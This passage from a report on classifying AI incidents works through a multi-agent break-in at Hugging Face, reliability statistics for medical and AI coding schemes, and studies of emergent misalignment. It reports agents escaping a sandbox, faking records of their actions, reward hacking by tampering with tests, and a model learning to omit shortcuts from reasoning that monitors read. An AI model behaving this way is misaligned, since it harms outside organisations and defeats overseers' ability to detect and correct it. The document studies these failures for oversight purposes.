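**Harm and severity.** H3 covers the exposed data and credentials and the work of repairing the systems. A coder more concerned about the private data could choose H6, for rights. The language model that labels events for the OECD's monitor has also been inconsistent. All eight entries list economic or property harm, but only the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) adds human or fundamental rights. The OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) treats the event as only a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred, even though its own summary describes disruption at Hugging Face.

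V2 is a judgement based on the repair work. Another coder could argue for V3, because nobody can take back copies of private code. A coder who graded the agents' behaviour instead would probably choose an even higher grade, since OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

**Source and system.** S3, a group of agents, is more accurate than a code for a single agent, because METR found that the agents achieved things together that even long-running agents probably couldn't have achieved alone. A coder who had to choose the one agent most responsible would have several candidates, including the agent that started the message board, the one that found the credentials and the one that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. ICD-11 handles drug interactions in a similar way. Southern and colleagues describe a patient who has a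 brain haemorrhage because an antibiotic interacted with a blood thinner. With the mode "drug interaction", the coder doesn't have to blame only one of the drugs.

Some coders would choose OpenAI as the source, because it set impossible tasks and ran the models with reduced safeguards. The draft code has no value for a developer's decisions, so these coders would have to use SY. A search for incidents caused by groups of agents would then miss the case.

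This incident needs two codes for the AI system involved. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. If the rules allowed only one system code, a coder would have to choose the research model, and a customer checking GPT-5.6 Sol's record would not find the break-in.

The agents were working in OpenAI's research environment (I7210), but the harm happened at a hosting company (I6311). I6311 follows the code for the harm and I7210 follows the code for the source, so their positions show which role each industry played. The airline case had only one industry to record.

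A4 is correct for the break-in, because nobody at OpenAI was watching the agents closely enough to notice it. But if the coder dates the start of the incident to June, A3 could apply. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity by agents in an earlier run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

**Failure mode.** At least three descriptions are reasonable:

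- *Unauthorised access (F3)* is what Hugging Face experienced.
- *Failed isolation (F4)* is what a security engineer at OpenAI might choose, since the agents could do no harm outside the test environment until they had found a way out.
- *Gaming a test (F2)* describes what the agents were trying to do.

The draft code allows all three, joined by plus signs, with the one closest to the harm first. Analysts who want to count each incident once can use only the first. This rule gives consistent totals, but it favours the victim's point of view. A regulator who looked only at first codes would file the case under break-ins and could overlook the problem with the test.

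OpenAI and METR also disagree about what the agents were trying to find. OpenAI reports that they were looking for solutions to the tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, since many of them were already confident that their tasks were impossible. If F2 had narrower codes for "seeking answers" and "seeking information about grading", the two organisations would choose different ones, but a search for F2 would still find both entries. With a hierarchy, coders who disagree about the details can still agree on the broader category.

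The code uses FY, "other specified", for the agents' attempts to falsify records of their own actions because none of the sample failure modes covers them. METR found clear signs of faked actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all apparently small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile, so the code is marked "d" for disputed. If coders often used FY for such attempts, that would justify adding a value for tampering with records.

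**Detection.** Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, using an AI-assisted system that looks for unusual activity, so the code is D2. OpenAI discovered it only after its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. But if a coder dates the start of the incident to June, the first detection is OpenAI's alert on 27 June, and the code changes to D3. The two codes would give opposite impressions of how well OpenAI monitors its models.

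**Certainty.** METR's findings are independent, but OpenAI chose the dates METR could investigate, and the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the transcripts. METR also didn't assess the extent of the damage, so the harm has a "p", which stands for the companies' own statements.

The answer F2 depends mostly on the agents' written reasoning, a kind of evidence that may become scarcer. Fortune reports that OpenAI's evaluations of Astra, a newer model, found a substantial decline in how much its written reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour. Coders may therefore have to mark more answers about a model's aims as inferred.

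### What a regulator could find out

If companies used such a code, a regulator could answer several questions without rereading the reports:

- How often do groups of agents gain unauthorised access to other organisations' systems? (S3 with F3)
- How often do unreleased models harm outsiders? (M2)
- Do victims notice incidents before developers do? (D1 and D2 compared with D3)
- Which companies never describe the system that failed? (MZ)
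- How many airline passengers have lost money because of false information from a chatbot? (I5110 with H3, S1 and F1)

The last search would count reported incidents rather than passengers, because the draft code has no axis for the number of victims. Designers would have to add one if regulators needed that count.

Shared codes could also help outsiders check companies' claims. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed its agents' takeover of a German wiki because the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Nobody can test that claim without knowing what OpenAI means by "similar". If it had published a code for each incident, readers could see which answers matched. The wiki case would probably share S3 with the break-in, but it had a different victim and perhaps a different main failure mode.

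The OECD's eight entries give some idea of which axes would be reliable. All eight list the same two industries and the same kind of victim, a business. But they describe the AI system's task in five different ways, including planning, "content generation" and "other". The language model's entries were based on different news articles, so some of the variation may come from the articles rather than the categories.

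Setting was also fairly easy to fill in once its position in the draft code showed whose industry it described. Severity and failure mode took more judgement. The boundary of the incident was hardest to decide, because moving the start from July to June could change the answers for autonomy and detection. Designers should therefore settle the rule for counting incidents before they refine the lists of values.

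Two cases are far too few to test a code, especially when the person who designs it also does the coding. ICD-11's three-part model had a milder version of this problem. Southern and colleagues report that the model did well in field tests, but the small group of coders had been trained and had helped develop the new codes. The researchers conclude that ordinary coders around the world still need to test it.

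## Do different coders give the same case the same code?

Researchers test a coding system by giving several people the same cases and having each code them alone. Medical researchers have run many such trials, and AI researchers have run far fewer. In the medical trials, the results depend heavily on how much detail the coders have to add.

### Allowing for luck

Two people who answer yes or no by tossing coins will agree about half the time, so a raw percentage can make a poor system look respectable. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) allows for luck:

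κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, provides figures for a worked example. The paper studies language models' mistakes on mathematics problems in eleven languages. One category of mistake is noticing a necessary detail and then dropping or misusing it. A language model acting as judge and a native speaker of each language decided whether 142 wrong answers belonged in this category:

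| | Person: yes | Person: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model: yes | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge model: no | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

1. The judge model and the people agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 answers, or 50.7%.
2. The judge model chose "yes" for 66.2% of the answers and the people for 36.6%. By chance, both would choose "yes" for 0.662 × 0.366 = 24.2% and both would choose "no" for 0.338 × 0.634 = 21.4%. Chance agreement is therefore about 45.7%.
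3. Kappa is (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.09.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is a similar measure, but it works with any number of coders and with missing answers. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Mapping the terminology of the early rescue chain* treats an alpha of 0.80 or more as satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.80 as tentative and anything lower as poor. Other researchers use more generous labels, so the alpha value is more informative than its label.

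Agreement is harder to interpret for rare categories. Suppose two coders each put 2 of 100 incidents under "loss of control", but not the same 2. They agree on 96 incidents, but chance would produce 96.08% agreement, so kappa is −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports this effect in a study of coding agents. A language model's kappa with human annotators was 0.85 for violations that involved reading files, but −0.02 for the much rarer violations that exhausted computing resources. A few disagreements can produce a low kappa for a rare category. In the 100-incident example, though, the 96% is more misleading than the kappa, because the coders disagreed about every incident that either had flagged.

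### The ICD-11 trials

China's national pilot gave hospital coders an exam on both single codes and clusters after two days of online training. In *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) picked one participant at random from each of 58 hospitals and compared the participants' codes for 25 short cases with agreed answers.

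| Cases | Whole code correct | Main stem code correct | Alpha for the whole code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 that needed no postcoordination | 91.4% | 93.7% | 0.852 |
| 18 that needed postcoordination | 79.1% | 91.6% | 0.761 |

The two groups contained different cases, so the 18 may have been harder. But coders chose the right stem code almost equally often in both groups, which suggests most of the drop came from the added codes. About two-thirds of the postcoordination errors were omissions, and most of the rest were wrong values. Order mattered little, since ignoring it raised alpha for the 18 cases only to 0.771.

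One case required the three-part model of harm, cause and mode, on which the draft AI code is based. A patient had lost hearing after a normal dose of the antibiotic gentamicin. Only 51.7% of the coders gave the correct cluster, AB53/PL00&XM3YS5/PL13.2, even though the question told them to use the model. Of the 47 who coded the harm correctly, 17 omitted or miscoded the cause or the mode. A single case can't establish how hard the model is to use, but real records may well be harder to code than this short exam question, and these coders came from leading hospitals.

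Chile's 2025 pilot found much higher agreement. According to *ICD-11 coding of hospital discharges in Chile*, physicians and coders agreed on the main diagnosis for 439 of 457 discharges (96%), with a kappa of 0.963. A national expert agreed with the physicians on 424 (93%). *ICD-11 and diabetes* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that 32 of the 33 errors in main diagnoses (97%) were omissions of postcoordination.

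Zhou and colleagues also describe a Korean trial with 172 cases and 815 lines of codes. Agreement on the ICD-11 codes was only 34.2%, and 22.9% for codes that needed postcoordination. The number of parts can't fully explain the gap between Korea and Chile, because Chile's secondary diagnoses also matched more than 90% of the time. Coders' training and experience made a significant difference in Korea, and the two trials may have counted matches differently. *Field testing a new ICD coding system*, which describes a Canadian trial of a 2018 draft of ICD-11, also calls training crucial to strong agreement.

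The other main error in Chile was a wrong code for the external cause, such as a fall. Coders had trouble with external causes in ICD-10 too. *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes*, a systematic review of injury coding, found a mean kappa of 0.672 for them, ranging from 0.480 to 0.928. Coders' agreement can therefore be only moderate even for causes as familiar as falls and car crashes.

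Two pharmacists agreed more often when they coded drug-related problems. In *Documentation of Drug-Related Problems with ICD-11*, Andrikyan, Jung-Poppe and colleagues (2022) report that the pharmacists initially agreed on 88% of 100 cases from a German hospital. Half the cases were adverse reactions and half were medication errors that had not caused harm.

The 88% may overstate agreement, because many of the codes had fewer parts to disagree about. WHO's sanctioning rules prevented the pharmacists from building the full three-part code for 35 of the 50 adverse reactions. For example, they couldn't link bleeding in the gut to an overdose of the blood thinner warfarin. They also couldn't attach a drug to any of the 50 harmless errors. Changing the order of the codes got round the rules for the adverse reactions, but records from hospitals that did this would no longer match those from other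 hospitals.

Andrikyan and colleagues also describe an error that fits three modes. A patient takes the blood pressure drug amlodipine with 40 mg of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. German prescribing information limits simvastatin to 20 mg in this combination. A coder could reasonably choose "contraindication", "overdose" or "drug interaction". Coders need a rule to choose between them, because more facts about the patient would not settle the choice. Andrikyan and colleagues want WHO to add such a rule to its guide.

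### The SNOMED CT trials

Early trials of SNOMED CT found low agreement. In one, three coding firms agreed on 33% of items. In another, physicians agreed on 44% or 53%, depending on which browser they used to look up the codes.

Newer results are mixed. In *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*, Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues (2018) compared two annotators' codes for 20 passages from medical records. Alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.64, depending on how strictly the researchers defined a match. Most disagreements came from carelessness or gaps in the annotators' knowledge, and far fewer from SNOMED CT itself. For instance, an annotator coded "MVT" as a multivitamin when it stood for three cancer drugs.

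In *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2025), two rheumatologists coded the same 291 lines from the diagnosis lists in outpatient letters. Their codes matched exactly for 73% of the lines. They matched for 82% of lines where both gave a single finding, but for only 8% of lines that needed several, such as "anxiety and depression". The trial left out postcoordination, so the low figure comes only from having to choose a set of separate codes.

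Many of the mismatched codes were closely related. In 95% of cases, the two rheumatologists' codes were on average no more than three steps apart in SNOMED CT's hierarchy. "Shoulder tendinitis", for example, is two steps below "disorder of tendon of shoulder region", so a search for the broader concept finds patients with either code. Exact matching therefore understates how useful the codes are for broad counts, though a closely related code doesn't help someone who needs the narrow category.

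### Why longer codes match less often

Agreement falls partly because a full match requires coders to agree on every axis. If two coders agree on each axis with probability *p*, and their disagreements on different axes are independent, they will agree on all *n* axes with probability *p*ⁿ. The draft AI code has eight axes, not counting certainty.

| Agreement on each axis | All of 2 axes | All of 3 axes | All of 8 axes |
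|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 66% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 43% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 17% |

Two coders who agree on each of the eight axes 90% of the time would give the same string for only 43% of incidents. Each code can also have its own certainty letter. If all eight do, the coders have sixteen judgements to agree on, and at the same 90% rate their strings would match for only 19% of incidents.

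Disagreements tend to fall on the same incidents, because one choice, such as which start date to give the Hugging Face break-in, can affect several axes. The share of strings that match could range from 20%, if no two disagreements fell on the same incident, to 90%, if they all fell on the same incidents.

But most searches don't need the whole string. A regulator looking for groups of agents that gained unauthorised access needs only the source and the failure mode, and two coders would agree on both for 81% of incidents in the 90% example. A trial of an AI code should therefore report agreement separately for each axis. A single figure for the whole string would be low even if coders agreed well on each of the eight axes, and it would hide which axis was unreliable if one was.

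### Forms, training and suggested codes

Medical coders agree more when they have less freedom in choosing codes. In *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders*, Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas (2018) had six final-year medical students code 602 items, using a very large collection of codes that includes SNOMED CT and ICD-10. Three students coded free-text eligibility rules for clinical trials, and the other three coded items from structured hospital forms. Halfway through, each student got an hour of training with a tool that suggests codes other people have used for similar text.

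| Items | Alpha before | Alpha after |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, all items | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Free text, one code from each student | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Free text, several codes | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Structured forms, all items | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Structured forms, one code from each student | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Structured forms, several codes | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Agreement on items with several codes hardly changed. Much of the improvement in free text came from students using single codes more often. All three students gave a single code for 20 of 142 items before the training and for 67 of 150 afterwards. The trial had no control group and used different forms in each half, so it can't separate the effect of the tool from the effects of training or practice.

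This is discouraging for the draft AI code, which has no ready-made combinations. But the students had to decide how many codes an item needed, while coders using the draft code would answer a fixed set of questions. Requiring an answer on each axis would also prevent the kind of omission that caused most of the postcoordination errors in China. Coders in a hurry could still choose "unspecified", but those answers would be easy to count.

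Software can also cause omissions. In the Chinese exam, the coding tool offered an exact match for "gastritis due to IgA vasculitis", an inflammation of the stomach caused by inflamed blood vessels. Nine of the 58 coders left out the compulsory code for the cause. Zhang and colleagues suspect the exact match made them think they had finished.

Better categories can also help. In a 2017 WHO field test, participants coded short descriptions of chronic pain, whose categories ICD-11 had reorganised. *Classification of chronic pain for the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11)* reports that they chose the correct code for 63.3% of the descriptions with ICD-11 and 42.1% with ICD-10, and found far fewer descriptions ambiguous with ICD-11. Low agreement on the first draft of a list is therefore not a reason to abandon it.

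### How well people agree about AI failures

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on 10 cases from the AI Incident Database and classified each case with five taxonomies.

Two of the taxonomies are ordered scales, so the researchers measured agreement on them with a weighted kappa. This penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing level 1 with level 4 counts nine times as much as confusing level 1 with level 2. The reviewers' weighted kappa was 0.56 for the risk levels in the EU's AI Act and only 0.31 for the severity of harm. The severity estimate should be the more precise of the two, because the reviewers rated ten types of harm for each incident and so produced 100 pairs of ratings. The researchers attribute the disagreements to incomplete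 reports, differences in the reviewers' experience and the amount of judgement the taxonomies require.

For the other three taxonomies, the researchers counted exact matches. With 10 incidents, changing one domain or subdomain answer moves the score by 10 percentage points, so small differences mean little. The researchers also chose the sample to include every domain in MIT's taxonomy, so it doesn't represent the whole database. CSET's procedure could support a larger trial because, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, two annotators classify each incident independently before a peer review.

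There is more evidence on failure modes, mostly from tests in which several AI agents work together. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes a study by Pan and colleagues, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, in which experts examined five systems on 150 tasks and identified 14 failure modes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the experts' kappa as 0.88, higher than many of the medical results. But these experts had helped identify the modes, so newcomers with only the written list might agree less.

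Later studies found lower agreement. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators sorted 536 failures into four categories, with more than one allowed per failure. All three chose exactly the same set for 52% of the failures, and their agreement was 0.574 on a version of kappa for more than two coders. They agreed more often on where the failure had happened, choosing the same point in 74% of cases. Agreement was lowest for the category covering agents that repeat themselves or stop making progress, which had a kappa of 0.374, and the researchers wrote an explicit rule for it. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports a similar kappa of 0.398 for four experts who judged failures such as agents giving each other incomplete or incorrect information.

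A category with a low kappa may still be usable. In Beesetty's study, a second native speaker of each language judged the same 142 answers about noticed and dropped details. On the 121 answers where both speakers gave a definite judgement, their kappa was 0.659, compared with 0.09 between the judge model and the first speakers. Beesetty then gave the same judge model the speakers' instructions, which had a narrower definition and a different example. Its kappa with the second speakers rose to 0.636 on the 106 answers where it also gave a definite judgement.

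The wording of the instructions therefore mattered more than whether the coder was a person or a machine. The two groups of people may have agreed partly because they had seen the same example, but a published code could include examples too. The coders agreed much better on the plain fact of whether the model's final answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.932 between the original judge model and the first group of people.

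### Language models as coders

Language models could code thousands of incidents that volunteers don't have time to read. MIT's AI Incident Tracker already uses one to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. In an early check, Mylius (*Scalable AI Incident Classification*, 2025) estimated that the model's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. Automated coding in medicine has had similar results. Del-Pinto and colleagues found that commercial software matched a panel's agreed SNOMED CT codes in 62% of cases, compared with 78% for the two rheumatologists.

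The June 2026 pilot tested eight language models against the answers the two reviewers agreed on after discussion. On MIT's causal taxonomy, all eight matched these answers more often than the reviewers had originally matched each other. On the seven domains, most models were close to the reviewers' original rate of agreement, and on the 24 subdomains, some fell short by about one incident.

The EU risk levels were harder, and four models did worse than chance (negative kappa). The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' explanations and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' level on every taxonomy.

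The researchers improved the instructions and tested them on the same 10 incidents, so the clarifications may not work as well on others. They plan to hold back some incidents for future checks.

The comparison with the reviewers is also uneven, because the model is scored against the agreed code while the reviewers are scored against each other. Suppose each of two reviewers' first answers matches the agreed code on 8 of 10 incidents, but they make their mistakes on different incidents. They will then match each other on only 6. A model that matches the agreed code on 8 will appear to beat the human level, although it is no more accurate than either reviewer.

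Repeating the test with the same model, or adding another model, gives only limited reassurance. When run three times on the same incident, Opus 4.6 gave the same classification 94% of the time and Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time, but a model can repeat the same mistake. Different models may agree very little. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models with identical instructions had an average kappa of 0.118. When models do agree, they may share an error. In Beesetty's study, a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with the original judge model (κ = 0.348) much more than either agreed with people.

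### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Coding is *reliable* if different coders give the same answer and *valid* if the answer is correct. Even careful coders can agree on an incorrect answer. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues' annotators gave identical codes for 67 of 231 phrases, but the experts who prepared the reference answers chose different codes for 17 of those 67.

Errors in the source material can also make a code invalid. Beesetty found that the Bengali and Chinese translations of two mathematics problems had lost a clause. The language models being tested had solved the problems as written, but their answers didn't match the answer key. The original judge model blamed a dropped detail in 27 of 32 cases, compared with 4 and 8 for the two groups of people. AI incident coders who all rely on the same faulty news story could make the same kind of mistake.

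Missing reports are a larger problem. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the AI Incident Database's records of self-driving car incidents with collisions that companies must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. For each source, they used the same rules to sort each of 85 months into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion".

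The phases matched in 15.3% of the months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Kappa was therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, but companies reported at least one collision in every month, so more than half the months couldn't match. Allowing for delays in news coverage didn't remove the difference. The comparison was between sources rather than coders, and perfect agreement on how to code each incident would still have left those 46 months without an incident in the database.

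Abraham and colleagues learned more by reading the reports themselves. They could tell from the places and companies involved when the self-driving car company Cruise expanded in California in 2022 and when it left the market after an accident in October 2023, changes that the automatic phases had missed. But they already knew the industry well and could check their findings against official data, which is seldom available for other kinds of AI.

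## Can AI failures be separated into independent parts?

Coding an incident on several axes assumes that a coder can judge each axis separately. That may be difficult for AI failures, because a single flaw in training can produce lies, insults and sabotage, and a single false answer can have several explanations. How much this matters depends on what "separable" means.

### Three meanings of "separable"

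- *Separate definitions.* Someone can explain what each axis asks without mentioning the answer on another axis. "Which bone is broken?" makes sense to a person who knows nothing about the fall.
- *Statistical independence.* Knowing the answer on one axis doesn't help anyone guess the answer on another.
- *Distinguishable failures.* A coder can tell one kind of failure from another, and can tell where one failure ends and the next begins.

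In a code built from parts, each part needs its own separate definition. Otherwise the part's meaning changes from case to case, as it did with SNOMED's old function axis. Coders must also be able to tell failures apart, or they will choose different codes for the same case.

The parts of an AI failure don't need to be statistically independent to be coded separately. Diabetes often causes kidney failure, and most elderly people with a broken hip have had a fall. ICD-11 has separate codes for all four and a way to link them. Separate codes also let researchers measure these connections. If one code covered both diabetes and kidney failure, nobody could use it to find out how many diabetics have healthy kidneys.

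Dependence between axes makes some answers less informative. If every incident involving a group of agents also involved unauthorised access, coding the access separately for those incidents would add no information. But an axis would become useless only if the overlap were nearly complete.

### One cause, many failures

The best-known evidence that AI failures are connected is *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a narrow set of 6,000 requests for Python code answered with code that had security flaws. The model then started giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it recommended violence as a way to get money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity.

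Training data other than insecure code can also trigger emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and asked each resulting model 44 unrelated questions. When asked for ways to make money fast, the model trained on wrong car-maintenance answers gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers had no such effect.

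About 120 examples of secure code were enough to almost eliminate the insecure-code model's harmful answers on the 44 questions. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, though some didn't return fully to normal. If one treatment reduces many kinds of misbehaviour together, they probably share a cause.

Several teams have found a similar spread after *reward hacking*, where a model earns its reward in training without doing the task as intended. Wang and colleagues studied a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks by tampering with the tests. It scored 0% on the 44 questions, so by that measure nothing else was wrong, but it had become more likely to claim results from tools it couldn't use and to remove safety checks when they got in the way of a goal. Domingues and colleagues cite two other studies from 2025 that did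 find emergent misalignment after reward hacking. Taylor and colleagues used harmless tasks, and MacDiarmid and colleagues used production training, the kind companies use to build their products.

Reward hacking can also spread from tasks where it does minor harm to tasks where it does serious harm. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning on minor-harm hacks raised the rate of successful hacks on serious-harm tasks from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the spread may be smaller in real work. The result is still a good reason to keep severity separate from failure mode, because the model was doing the same thing in the minor-harm and serious-harm tasks and only the harm differed.

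### How closely the failures move together

Domingues and colleagues measured how much different kinds of misbehaviour increase together. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 harmful training sets, producing 104 models. They tested these on up to 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, leaving out any item on the same subject as the training. Two language models judged the answers.

The measure of change, or *shift*, allows for the fact that some behaviours were already common:

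shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model's rate of deception rises from 40% to 70%, it has covered half the remaining distance to 100%, so the shift is 0.5. For comparison, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on harmless answers, nearly all to the same questions.

| Behaviour | Shift after harmful training | Shift after harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
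| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Hostility to humans | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 |

All eight behaviours became more common. To see whether they rose independently, Domingues and colleagues looked for patterns in how the models differed. The main pattern, in which all eight behaviours rise or fall together, accounts for 77.5% of the variation. The second, mostly deception, accounts for 9.8%, and the third, mostly help with weapons, accounts for 4.1%.

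They summarise this as an *effective dimension*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. The squares of the three largest shares are 0.601, 0.010 and 0.002, and the rest add about 0.001, so the effective dimension is about 1 / 0.614 = 1.63. It would be 1 if all eight behaviours varied together perfectly and 8 if they varied independently. Shuffling the data at random gives 7.38. The calculation removes average differences between the training sets, so it may make the behaviours look more alike than they are.

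These failures can be distinguished, although they are clearly not statistically independent, and a single score would hide real differences between them. The usual test for emergent misalignment has only eight questions. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on this test, and in 68% of these pairs at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. One model, Gemma-4-31B, had an average shift of 0.425 for deception and only 0.001 for hallucination.

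The figures also describe rates across many answers, whereas a coder classifies one incident at a time. Flu and colds both become more common in winter, but a laboratory test can still show which one a patient has. Similarly, a coder can easily tell a racist answer from a bomb recipe, even if the same training made both more likely.

Telling one occurrence from the next is harder. A company could fine-tune a model badly and deploy it in thousands of conversations before anyone noticed. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs, or spreads across many deployments of one model, should count as one incident or many. Medicine has the same problem when a contaminated batch of a drug harms many patients. Each patient gets a separate record, and the batch number links them. The exact version of the fine-tuned model could link AI incident records in the same way.

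### Why one trait can spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, or training by reward. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures behind these changes. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

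*Physics of RL* offers a similar hypothesis based on a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is varied enough.

If this is right, one trait could cause failures that look unrelated. A model that seeks reward might cheat on a coding test, flatter a user who gives ratings, and fake a log that a grader reads. These count as one failure mode or three depending on the remedy, as with the break-in and the visa applications. An incident code can avoid the dispute by recording three failure modes and putting the common trait, if anyone can establish it, on a separate axis for causes.

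Causes can be hard to separate too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of the training data, from requests for advice to coding or the reverse, greatly reduced misalignment even though the content stayed the same. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found this misalignment highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. An incident coder who entered only "trained on bad advice" would therefore leave out part of the cause.

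### One false statement, several causes

The reverse problem is that one visible failure can come about in several ways. Suppose a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund rule. It may never have had the right rule. It may have had the rule but gone along with what the customer seemed to want. Or its training may have rewarded confident answers more than accurate ones. With access to the model, an investigator could try to find out which:

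| Possible cause | What the investigator could do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Ask the question in neutral words, several times | The model never gives the right rule |
| Deference to the user | Ask again as a customer who expects the opposite | The answer changes to match |
| Training pressure | Ask a version of the model from before the training | The earlier version gives the right rule or admits it doesn't know |

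These checks can give mixed results, because training may have made the model deferential or erased the knowledge. Domingues and colleagues warn that even in their controlled experiment, a wrong answer may reflect lost knowledge rather than a change in the model's disposition. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift, at 0.565, but it also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misbehaviour may have been ignorance. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability, 5.9 points, but its shift was only 0.217, so ignorance probably isn't the whole explanation.

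Even deference has distinct forms. Domingues and colleagues tested sycophancy with three kinds of question. After harmful training, the average shift was 0.248 on political questions. It was 0.005, indistinguishable from no change, when the user challenged an earlier answer by asking "Are you sure?"

The clearest evidence for training pressure comes from the o3-mini model that learned to cheat. As training went on, it became more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tool it needed. Wang and colleagues gave a comparison model the same programming tasks with a stricter grader, and that model's rate of such answers fell.

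People who code real incidents can rarely run any of these checks. Li and colleagues note that they had only public information, so they couldn't examine the components of the systems in their 499 cases.

The popular labels "hallucination" and "deception" are therefore poor choices for a failure-mode axis. "Deception" implies that the model knew its statement was false, and "hallucination" usually implies that it didn't. A coder can't choose between them without deciding the cause, so the failure-mode and cause axes no longer have separate definitions. The draft code's "false or misleading output" avoids this problem because a coder only has to compare the statement with the facts.

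### Google's hidden shortcuts

Training can also change how visible a failure is. In October 2026 Google described a training run for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The training penalised shortcuts, also called reward hacking, but the penalty accidentally also applied to the written reasoning. The model could therefore reduce the penalty by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

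The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of the training:

- Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%.
- Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

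Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some set of tasks at the start, and that the 26% rise in signs means 26% more shortcuts:

| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | +310% |

On these assumptions, a monitor that caught exactly the shortcuts the model mentioned would show a 10% improvement while the real number of shortcuts rose by 26%. A cruder monitor that counted suspicious words would show a 61% improvement.

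Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grading process could no longer see the reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of that run as at the start, which suggests that the penalty did cause the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. However, the run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models.

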